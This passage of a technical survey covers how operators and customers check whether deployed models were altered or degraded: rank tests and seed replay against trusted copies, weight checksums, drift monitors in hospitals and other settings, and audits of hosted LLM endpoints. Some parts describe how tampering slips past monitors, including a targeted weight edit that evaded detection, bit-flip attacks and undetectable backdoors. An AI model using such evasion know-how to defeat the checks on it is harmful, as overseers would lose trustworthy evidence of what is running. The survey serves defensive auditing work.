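A classifier that judges one reply at a time could still miss a signal that shows up across many replies, but only a very weak one. If the classifier's true accuracy were 51%, distinguishing it from guessing would take about 27,000 replies at 5% false positive and false negative rates. The methods that do better compare each reply with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model.

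### Ranking replies against a trusted copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask how typical the provider's replies would be if they came from the advertised model. Their test needs only text from the provider, but the auditor must run a genuine copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models. It has four steps:

1. Send each prompt to the provider once, and to the trusted copy 100 times.
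2. Score every reply with the trusted copy. At each position, rank all tokens by probability, find the rank of the token in the reply and take its logarithm. The score is the average over the reply.
3. Find what share of the trusted copy's replies to that prompt have a lower score than the provider's reply, breaking ties at random. This share is the provider's percentile.
4. Test whether the percentiles for all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

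For example, if a reply's four tokens rank first, first, third and second, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45. If 75 of the 100 trusted replies score lower, its percentile is 0.75.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n percentiles sorted from lowest to highest, r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four percentiles of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are nearly evenly spaced and give a test statistic of 0.02. Percentiles of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 are all too high and give 0.36, just below the 5% threshold for four prompts. The same pattern over 100 prompts would easily exceed the threshold.

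Zhu and colleagues compared the log-rank score with four others, including the reply's log-likelihood and the trusted copy's entropy over the reply. Log-rank consistently separated the models best, so an auditor who recorded only entropy would have had a weaker test.

They then simulated a provider that sends some share of its requests to a quantised model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both tests were limited to 100 replies from the provider.

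| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, model equality testing | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

An uninformative test would score 5%, so neither test was much use against 8-bit quantisation. Partial substitution is even harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's replies with those of its 8-bit version, model equality testing detected the change at no more than its false-alarm rate.

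The rank test did much better with larger changes. Its average detection rate was 86–90% for hidden system prompts that tried to disable a model's safeguards. It also detected low-rank fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples. This kind of fine-tuning was hard to detect in the TinyChange benchmark, but that benchmark used a learning rate 100 times lower.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the tests on commercial services. The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B from two providers as different from the local copy in 96% and 99% of trials. A genuine copy on a different type of GPU set off the test 9% of the time, above the intended 5%. These results do not show why the services behaved differently. One service's Mistral 7B set off model equality testing every time because it dropped the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%.

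### Replaying the provider's random choices

Both tests have to allow for random sampling, since an honest provider can give many different replies to the same prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this freedom. Software draws its random numbers from a seed, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. Many servers sample by adding a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature τ, to each token's logit zᵢ. They then choose the token with the highest total:

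chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + τ × gᵢ

An auditor who knows the seed, the sampling code and the weights can calculate which token the provider should have chosen. Token-DiFR runs the provider's reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and compares the two choices at each position. The score is zero where the tokens match, and otherwise it is the capped difference between the totals of the auditor's token and the provider's. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

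Suppose the trusted copy gives "blue" a logit of 2.0 and "gray" 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.7. At temperature 1, adding these gives totals of 2.1 and 2.2, so an honest provider should choose "gray". A quantised model with logits of 2.15 and 1.45 would get totals of 2.25 and 2.15 and choose "blue", for a score of 0.1. Without the seed, the auditor would see nothing odd, because "blue" is the more probable of the two.

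Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. They calculated the AUC only for false-alarm rates up to 1%, which is stricter than the usual AUC. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Even when the configuration had small errors, more than 95% of tokens often matched the trusted copy's, so most tokens contributed no evidence.

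Comparing Token-DiFR with the rank test shows how much knowing the seed helps detection. Using the rank test, Zhu and colleagues mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantisation from 100 replies of up to 30 tokens each, at most 3,000 tokens in total. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR detects such differences within a few thousand tokens. It also needs only one pass per reply, whereas the rank test generates 100 local replies for each prompt.

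Cross-entropy, the average negative logprob that the trusted copy gives to the provider's tokens, is the closest of their methods to ordinary output monitoring. It doesn't require a seed, but for changes such as quantisation it needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Like any average, it can also miss two changes that cancel out. When the researchers combined quantisation with a temperature that brought the average back to normal, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

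Cross-entropy outperformed the standard version of Token-DiFR in one case. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs pooled from several types of GPU, only cross-entropy detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Token-DiFR missed it because the differences between GPUs made the scores from honest runs too variable. Restricting the comparison to matching hardware solved this.

An auditor doesn't need the seed at temperature 0, because the provider should always choose the most probable token. Customers can therefore check open-weight services today, but only for requests at temperature 0.

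### Checking closed models with the provider's help

These methods all require a copy of the weights, which auditors don't have for most of the leading commercial models. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic, then asks the provider to prove how far the logits it used were from those of the committed model.

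Such proofs take a lot of computation, but a few can be enough. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of a bad reply has a 1% chance of exposing the cheating. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits would catch it 95% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that the system reduces throughput by less than 1%. They assume that the provider cannot recognize the auditor's requests, and the provider must also agree to the scheme.

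Trusted hardware is another option, since some recent GPUs can certify what software and weights they are running. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by 15% for a single request and 3% for 64 simultaneous ones. This approach also depends on the provider's cooperation, and customers have to trust the chip maker.

### How much identical requests differ

A difference is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the variation from a server running the unaltered model. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured this variation across batch sizes at temperature 0. They compared each token with the output of software that gives the same result for every batch size, and stopped counting at the first mismatch because later tokens would be based on different preceding text. The table shows how often the token changed.

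| Model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51% | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.27% | 0.86% | 0.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.84% | 0.61% | 0.47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 1.09% | 1.02% | 1.16% |

Even these low per-token rates would change most long replies. If each token had an independent 0.48% chance of changing, only 24% of 300-token replies would be unchanged. At 1.27%, only 2% would be.

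This helps explain why Cai and colleagues found no exact matches when they compared several services with local copies on 100 prompts at temperature 0. Batching alone might not explain the result, though. At a rate of 0.48%, some replies should have matched unless most were 1,000 tokens or longer, so the services probably also differed in their software or settings. Token-DiFR is less affected by such differences because it continues from the provider's own tokens, so an early mismatch doesn't make the rest of the reply count as different.

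Most changes were between leading candidates. For the Llama and Qwen models, the alternative was always among the top three tokens, and among the top two 94–99% of the time. But near-ties are much more common than actual changes. To catch every change in advance, Chu and colleagues had to recheck 19% of tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for the DeepSeek model.

### How much honest copies differ

Auditors who compare weights instead of outputs to avoid this noise face a similar problem, because two untampered copies of a quantised model can also differ. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied GGUF files, a popular format for running models on personal computers. A model's developer may sign the original weights, but users typically download a quantised file that someone else produced from them. Checking that file means repeating the quantisation and comparing the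 results.

When Liu and Tsai quantised a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the default software on two types of computer produced different files from the same weights. One processor rounded after multiplying and again after adding, while the other rounded only once, after both operations. This sometimes led the software to choose a slightly different step size. With a common 4-bit format, 0.22% of the weights differed.

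The median difference in a weight between honest builds was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same part of the model. Changing a weight's stored value by a single step, the smallest direct edit possible, moved the weight by a median of 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of honest builds, at most 0.19% of weights had moved that far. With 0.19% as the alarm threshold, they detected every simulated case of random tampering that affected at least 0.2% of the weights.

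This rule had no false alarms on the five pairs, but only because the threshold was set using those pairs. It was also correct on the one other honest file tested, but one file is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The threshold would let through about two million random edits. A targeted edit evaded all of the statistics and changed the model's answer on two of three test prompts.

Making untampered copies identical is a better solution, because any edit then shows up as a different hash. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting did this for all four formats they tested on both types of computer. It changed perplexity (the exponential of the average negative logprob per token, where lower is better) by only 0.06%. Few people can use this check yet, because none of 198 popular repositories recorded the full build environment. Liu and Tsai still reproduced seven of eight published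 files exactly on one type of computer, after supplying details that the publishers' descriptions had left out.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

Someone who can see only a classifier's labels has much less to compare. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) suggested choosing test inputs, called markers, whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model. The best markers lie near a decision boundary, where two classes are almost equally probable. One of their methods slightly perturbs the weights of a private copy of the model and keeps the inputs whose labels change most easily. Another adjusts inputs until they are close to a boundary. The owner stores the original labels and later checks whether any have changed.

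If each marker has an independent probability p of changing, the number needed to detect tampering with probability c is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% detection, that is seven markers if p is 50% and 459 if it is 1%.

Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false alarms are impossible because an unaltered model always gives the same labels. This holds only if the model is fully deterministic. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing each label, a check with 459 markers would raise a false alarm 37% of the time. The equivalent method for language models, which uses border inputs, deals with this by repeating each prompt and comparing how often each answer appears.

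### Damage that ordinary outputs hide

Markers are useful because tampering can leave ordinary behavior almost unchanged. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a face-recognition model with a hidden trigger. Its accuracy on normal test images had fallen by only 2.35%. Monitoring average confidence or class distribution might not detect such a small change.

Comparing individual labels is more sensitive. If the fall was 2.35 percentage points, at least 2.35% of the labels must have changed, so 194 ordinary test images would include at least one changed label 99% of the time. Comparing labels on ordinary images won't detect backdoors that change the model's outputs only on triggered inputs, such as those that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable.

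A change can also do widespread damage with little effect on average probabilities. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, reproduced an attack that flips a small number of bits in a language model's weights while keeping its text fluent. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 70% to 37%, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 10.89 to 12.3, equivalent to a drop of 0.12 nats per token in average logprob.

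An ordinary change of topic in live traffic could easily hide a shift of that size. On a fixed text the shift should stand out, since it is about 200 times the difference between Liu and Tsai's two honest builds of a smaller model. An operator would know something was wrong, but could hardly tell from the size of the shift that accuracy had almost halved. A cruder attack on the same model raised perplexity to about 65,000, which almost any monitor would detect.

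### Checking the weights directly

An operator who controls the server can check the weights directly. Checking the stored file's hash doesn't detect changes to the copy in memory, where faults or deliberate interference can flip bits. Rehashing all the weights each time the model runs would be slow.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a faster check for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. It divides the weights into groups, adds up each group using secret plus and minus signs, and keeps two bits of the sum M as a signature:

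first bit = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, second bit = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. If M is 300, the signature is (1, 0). Flipping the most significant bit of a weight changes M by 128. If that raises M to 428, the signature becomes (1, 1). The system recalculates the signatures as the weights leave main memory and compares them with a protected copy.

In tests of RADAR, ten chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 70% to 0.2%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten and added less than 1% to the running time. Setting the flagged groups of weights to zero restored accuracy to 61–66%, depending on group size. Because the check uses exact arithmetic on stored integers, unchanged weights can't cause a statistical false alarm. But a small change to a group's checksum M, such as from 300 to 304, doesn't change the signature, so the method is suited to detecting large errors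 rather than subtle edits.

SANAI detects and repairs errors. It calculates check bits from the most significant bits of the most sensitive layers, and uses a secret key to hide them in the least significant bits of other layers. Rahaman and colleagues tested it on Qwen2 0.5B with attacks of 1 to 100 bit flips. It detected and exactly corrected the flips in all 20 trials, with no false alarms, but this result is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 14%. SANAI also restored Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 37% to 70%.

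SANAI protects only the layers that the operator selects. In one test on ResNet-18, it corrected every error in the protected tenth of the model, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the rest. Protecting more of the model takes more check bits. Without extra memory, these have to be stored in the unprotected layers, which have room for enough of them to cover about 48% of the weights.

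These checks deal with different threats, as the table shows.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes or markers | Access to the service and earlier outputs | Weight or serving changes that affect the probes | Changes that affect only other inputs |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy of the model | Substitution, 4-bit quantisation, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts | Most 8-bit quantisation; backdoors already in the trusted copy |
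| Token-DiFR | A trusted copy, the sampling code and usually the seed | Quantisation, wrong sampling settings, sampling bugs | Very small changes on mixed hardware; backdoors already in the trusted copy |
| Hash of the weights file | The file and a trusted hash | Any later edit to the file | Errors in memory; serving changes |
| RADAR and SANAI | Control of the server | Bit flips in the parts they protect | Small or unprotected weight changes; serving changes; backdoors already present |

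The main gap in weight checks is that they miss changes in how a model is served. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug in which the server picked 1% of tokens at random from the top few options instead of sampling them according to the model's probabilities. Token-DiFR detected the bug on Llama 3.1 8B, but a hash of the weights would have missed it because the weights were unchanged.

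## Classifiers followed over time on real data

In a deployed system, patients, customers, equipment and record-keeping can all change in the same month. Studies that follow a classifier through such changes and later collect the correct labels show how well its output statistics track changes in its error rate.

### Chest radiographs before and after COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They collected 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They fine-tuned a neural network on 10,000 scans from early 2016 to recognize 14 findings, such as pneumonia, then ran it on later scans. Software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

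They compared three detectors, none of which needs labels:

- The image-based detector uses a second network to compress each radiograph into 512 numbers.
- The output-based detector uses the classifier's 14 probabilities, a version of black box shift detection.
- The combined detector uses both.

Each detector runs a two-sample test on an older and a newer set of scans. For COVID-19, the sets were 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. The combined detector flagged the start of the first wave and later its end, though with a delay. The AUC for diagnosis hardly changed. Radiologists could see the shift themselves, because a previously uncommon pattern of hazy lungs suddenly became frequent and fewer people came in with other illnesses.

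The main results show the COVID-19 series only for the combined detector, so it is unclear whether a detector using the outputs alone would have flagged the wave. The outputs probably provided much of the signal, since the output-based detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one in later tests with artificial shifts.

Because the reference window moves, the difference between the two periods should fade once both fall within the pandemic, even if the patients are still unlike those in the training data. A detector built this way detects sudden changes well but could miss one that takes years.

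Kore and colleagues created the artificial shifts by replacing part of the newer set with patients from a single group. A "40% increase" in men means that 40% of the newer images come only from men and the rest come from the usual mix. If half the patients were men originally, their share would rise to 70%. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined detector's p-value fell below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1, even for a 50% increase.

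This is a very insensitive way to detect a change in the proportion of men and women among patients. A hospital that counted the men and women in its records would need only about 90 patients from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one sex's share from 50% to 70%. Counting is clearly better for groups a hospital already records. Image and output detectors are more useful for changes nobody thought to record, such as a new disease.

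Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. With 4,000 images, the combined detector caught a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but caught increases in inpatients or in patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. Part of this difference comes from how the increases are defined. Young adults were only 6% of patients, so a 5% increase nearly doubles their share, to 11%, while a 30% increase in the over-65s takes them from 62% to 73%. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, though, because an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues don't know the cause, and they warn that a monitor like this might protect some groups of patients better than others.

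They also didn't correct for repeated testing, so some of the detections may be false alarms.

### What a stable AUC leaves out

The COVID-19 result doesn't establish that the alarm was about a harmless change, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the AUC therefore could not measure failures to recognize it. Averaging over findings also hides changes. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more.

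The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the probabilities become badly wrong. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to the models or their thresholds. The table gives the results before deployment, in the first six months and after that. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

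| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a CT or MR scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration worsened within months while the AUC barely changed. A hospital using a fixed risk threshold would have flagged the wrong number of patients as high-risk.

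Kopanitsa did not test output confidence as a warning signal. The most useful early signs were operational: more missing inputs and longer delays before data reached the model. In all four models, missing inputs were much more strongly associated with declining calibration than changes in patient demographics were. These are correlations from four models in one organization, but missing inputs are easy to log and, unlike a fall in confidence, can help locate the cause of a problem.

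Some hospitals might use clinicians' agreement with the model as a substitute for labels. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this with two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. Readers accepted or rejected the tools' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, although the researchers had drawn the cases at random from one fixed set and neither vendor had updated its model. The rise probably came from the readers, who may have learned how the tools worked or come to trust them too much, but without correct labels it's impossible to tell which from agreement alone.

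The tools' outputs were mostly stable, but Luis and colleagues could report this for only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late. An operator who wants to compare outputs over years has to keep them from the start.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred from an alarm about the classifier's performance, a question the COVID-19 result leaves open. The study is a controlled test, not a time series. It tested two published chest X-ray classifiers with fixed weights, each trained on a different American collection, on five findings in images from a third collection.

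Both classifiers condense a radiograph into 1,024 internal numbers, and the last layer computes the logits from these. Some changes to the internal numbers have no effect on the logits. For example, if a logit is the sum of two of them, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second leaves it the same. Badea and colleagues made six such changes, comparable in size to those caused by real image damage. None of the six changed a prediction, but a monitor tracking a 64-number summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all of them. A monitor tracking the five logits correctly raised none.

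They then altered the images with ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, brightness and rotation, each at three strengths. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of 3–7%.

The researchers measured harm as the increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They tested whether a statistic computed without labels could predict this harm. For each test, they learned the relationship between the statistic and the harm from nine kinds of image change on one classifier, then applied it to the tenth kind on the other classifier. The table shows the prediction error divided by the error from guessing the average harm, so values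 below 1 are better than guessing. Only the Brier column was part of the planned analysis.

| Statistic | Brier score | Loss of AUC | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Two-sample distance between representations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The shift in average probabilities, which any operator can log, predicted damage to the probabilities well, but it was worse than guessing at predicting how much the ranking or the yes-or-no decisions would suffer. The representation monitor had the opposite pattern. The image changes reduced calibration error in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and image change.

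Badea and colleagues therefore recommend different responses to different alarms. If the representation shifts but the outputs don't, the operator should check the scanners, image processing and routing without assuming that diagnosis has got worse. The operator should recalibrate the model or return to an earlier version only with evidence from the outputs or delayed labels, or under a rule agreed in advance.

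These results may not carry over to a hospital, because neither classifier reached the researchers' minimum AUC of 0.75 and the images were artificially blurred rather than taken with a new scanner. Two other networks did pass 0.75 and showed a similar gap, with alarms in 57 of 60 cases when monitoring the representation and 36 of 60 when monitoring the logits.

They also found that seven of the 18 outputs in the published classifiers, including those for nodules and masses, were effectively disconnected and stayed constant whatever the image showed. An operator who tracked these outputs would learn nothing from their stability.

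### Telegram and Reddit over five periods

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, followed two text classifiers on real posts. The first predicts whether a message from one of eleven Telegram channels about war will be in the most forwarded third or the least forwarded third. The second makes a similar prediction for upvotes on Reddit posts about climate. They trained each classifier on 4,000 examples from the first period and did not retrain it. As a signal that needs no labels, they used mean uncertainty, which is one minus the maximum probability, averaged over each period's posts.

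| Telegram, 2026 | Mean uncertainty | Error rate | Reddit | Mean uncertainty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

Shakhovska and colleagues report a rank correlation between uncertainty and error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, and conclude that the signal anticipates failure. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values. If d is the difference between a period's two ranks and n is the number of periods, then

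ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On Telegram, error rose every month, so its ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranks for uncertainty are 1, 2, 5, 4 and 3 (April must have been slightly above May before rounding). The squared differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

Five values can be ordered in 120 ways. Of these, 21 give a correlation of 0.60 or more (one-sided p = 17.5%), and only five give 0.90 or more (p = 4.2%). The Telegram result could therefore easily be due to chance, while the Reddit result is suggestive.

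Even 4.2% overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes the five periods could have come in any order. Error rose steadily in both series, so anything else that tends to rise over time will correlate with it. The date alone has a rank correlation of 1.0 with error in both, higher than that of the uncertainty signal. The correlation supports the modest conclusion that uncertainty and error both ended higher than they began. An operator can't use it to judge how large a rise in uncertainty is serious, or to predict whether uncertainty will rise the next time error does.

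The Telegram correlation also depends heavily on the first period, January, and drops to 0.20 without it. The January error rate may be too low. Increasing the training set from 300 to 4,000 messages raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in January but by only five in February. That could happen if some January test messages, or close copies of them, were also in the training data, although topics specific to January might contribute. Reddit's first year shows a similar gap.

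The sizes of the changes are more worrying than the correlations. From January to May, the Telegram model's average confidence fell by three percentage points while its accuracy fell by 21. The difference-of-confidences method would have estimated May accuracy at 84%, when it was 65%. The share of messages on which the model was confidently wrong rose from 1.7% to 10.3%.

Uncertainty had also stopped rising by March, while the error rate rose another seven points. To measure input shift, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell each month's messages from January's. It did this best in March and less well afterwards. The model's uncertainty therefore seems to have tracked how unfamiliar the messages were rather than its error rate. One possible reason is concept drift, if readers' tastes kept changing after the language of the posts had settled.

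Uncertainty was still somewhat useful for individual posts. When the model classified only the 70% of posts with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit.

### Loans and malware

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cited earlier on pure concept drift, also provides a longer series. It follows a credit model trained on 2008 Lending Club loans over 1.37 million loans issued through 2018. Entropy is scaled from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between each year's confidence values and those of 2008.

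| Year | Loans in default | Entropy | Gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 2013 | 16% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The entropy alarm, set at 0.5, was on from the first year of monitoring. By 2012 the alarms for entropy, confidence, risk scores and inputs were all on, and they stayed on until the series ended. These alarms were correct, since the borrowers no longer resembled those of 2008. But an alarm that stays on for years can't signal a further change. The moving reference window in the COVID-19 study has the opposite weakness, because old changes become part of the reference and no longer set off the alarm.

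Entropy and confidence were also furthest from their 2008 values in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted. They then moved partway back while defaults rose to 27%. A model's outputs can therefore return toward their earlier values while the outcomes it is supposed to predict move further from theirs. These figures don't prove that the model was failing, because the default rate is not its error rate.

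Malware detection is a harder test because malware writers try to avoid detection. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, evaluated ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months up to December 2024. Each month they retrained the classifiers on 50 to 400 newly labeled apps, chosen because the classifiers' confidence on them was low. Every classifier's monthly F1 score still trended downward. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence, where reliable means that wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones.

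They also simulated a security team that sets aside the least confident predictions for human review. For most of the classifiers, F1 on the remaining apps fell, which suggests that low confidence was a poor guide to the mistakes. One well-known method's errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical. Average confidence would be a weak warning sign for such a classifier, because new malware could look like something familiar.

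Herzog and colleagues found that F1 fell steeply on their main dataset, slightly on a second and not at all on two others. Because they retrained the models every month, a shift in confidence could also come from the new weights.

Labels can also change. *McNdroid* (2026) examined Android apps from 2013 to 2025 whose labels researchers later revised. Among apps from 2016, classifiers using features of the app's code had an average entropy of 0.48 on those with revised labels and 0.34 on the rest, so high entropy was some indication that a label was doubtful. The difference had nearly disappeared by 2023–2025, though those years had fewer revised labels and the estimates are less stable.

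### Quiet monitors and needless alarms

Unnecessary alarms waste time on investigations, and staff who get them repeatedly learn to ignore the monitor. A monitor that misses real degradation can do more harm, because its silence gives the operator a reason not to look. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports both problems in one simulated system. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One label-free monitor never raised an alarm. Another, which checked 22 input features separately, raised scattered alarms from the start, and these were unrelated to the size of the drift.

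For many systems, it makes sense to label a small random sample on a schedule, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. On Telegram, about 85 labeled messages would have been enough to distinguish March's error rate of 27.5% from January's 13.4%, with a 5% chance of a mistake in each direction. Distinguishing May's 34.6% from March's 27.5%, the part of the decline that did not show up in the uncertainty, would have taken about 460. Forwarding counts are public and available quickly, so either sample would have been easy to label.

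In other settings, labels arrive slowly. In the simulation, an alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, and several steps later when they took a week. When labels took months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended. An operator facing such long delays depends on output and input monitoring, despite its gaps, and has more reason to pay for early expert review when an alarm goes off.

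A shift alarm can also show that the labeled sample needs to change. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model on 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients. Suppose the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, so the check gives an accuracy of about 91%. If the patients become 90% women, the true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the check will still give about 91% until the hospital changes whom it samples.

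## Long-running tests of language model services

Customers of a language model service can't see its weights, servers or update schedule. Several groups have sent fixed prompts to commercial services to find out how often the outputs change. Unlike in laboratory experiments, nobody outside the provider knows what was altered, so these groups can't treat the number of alarms as the number of true changes.

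### An audit against Meta's weights

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used model equality testing, which compares sampled text, to check whether hosted Llama models matched the weights that Meta had published. They tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) at nine companies. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits, since a provider could reasonably use either. An endpoint failed only if its text differed significantly from both in at least half of ten repeated tests.

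Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. By the test's measure of distance, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. The text from Perplexity's model was also less varied. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it named the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while Meta's weights gave varying details. A server using a lower temperature than the customer requested would produce this pattern, but so would other changes.

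Passing the audit didn't prove that a provider had left a model unchanged. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, and all its endpoints passed. It was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect outputs. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, but the group shared no results with any provider before publication. A failure wasn't proof of wrongdoing, because Cai and colleagues found that copies of the same model could differ widely on this measure, even at Together AI. They attribute this to differences in the software that runs the models.

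The 2024 results say little about these companies today, and a single audit can't show whether a service changes from week to week.

### Hourly logprobs from 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from 10 providers in 2025. They sent requests every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is a total of one year of observation, from one endpoint or added up across several.

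| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
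| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

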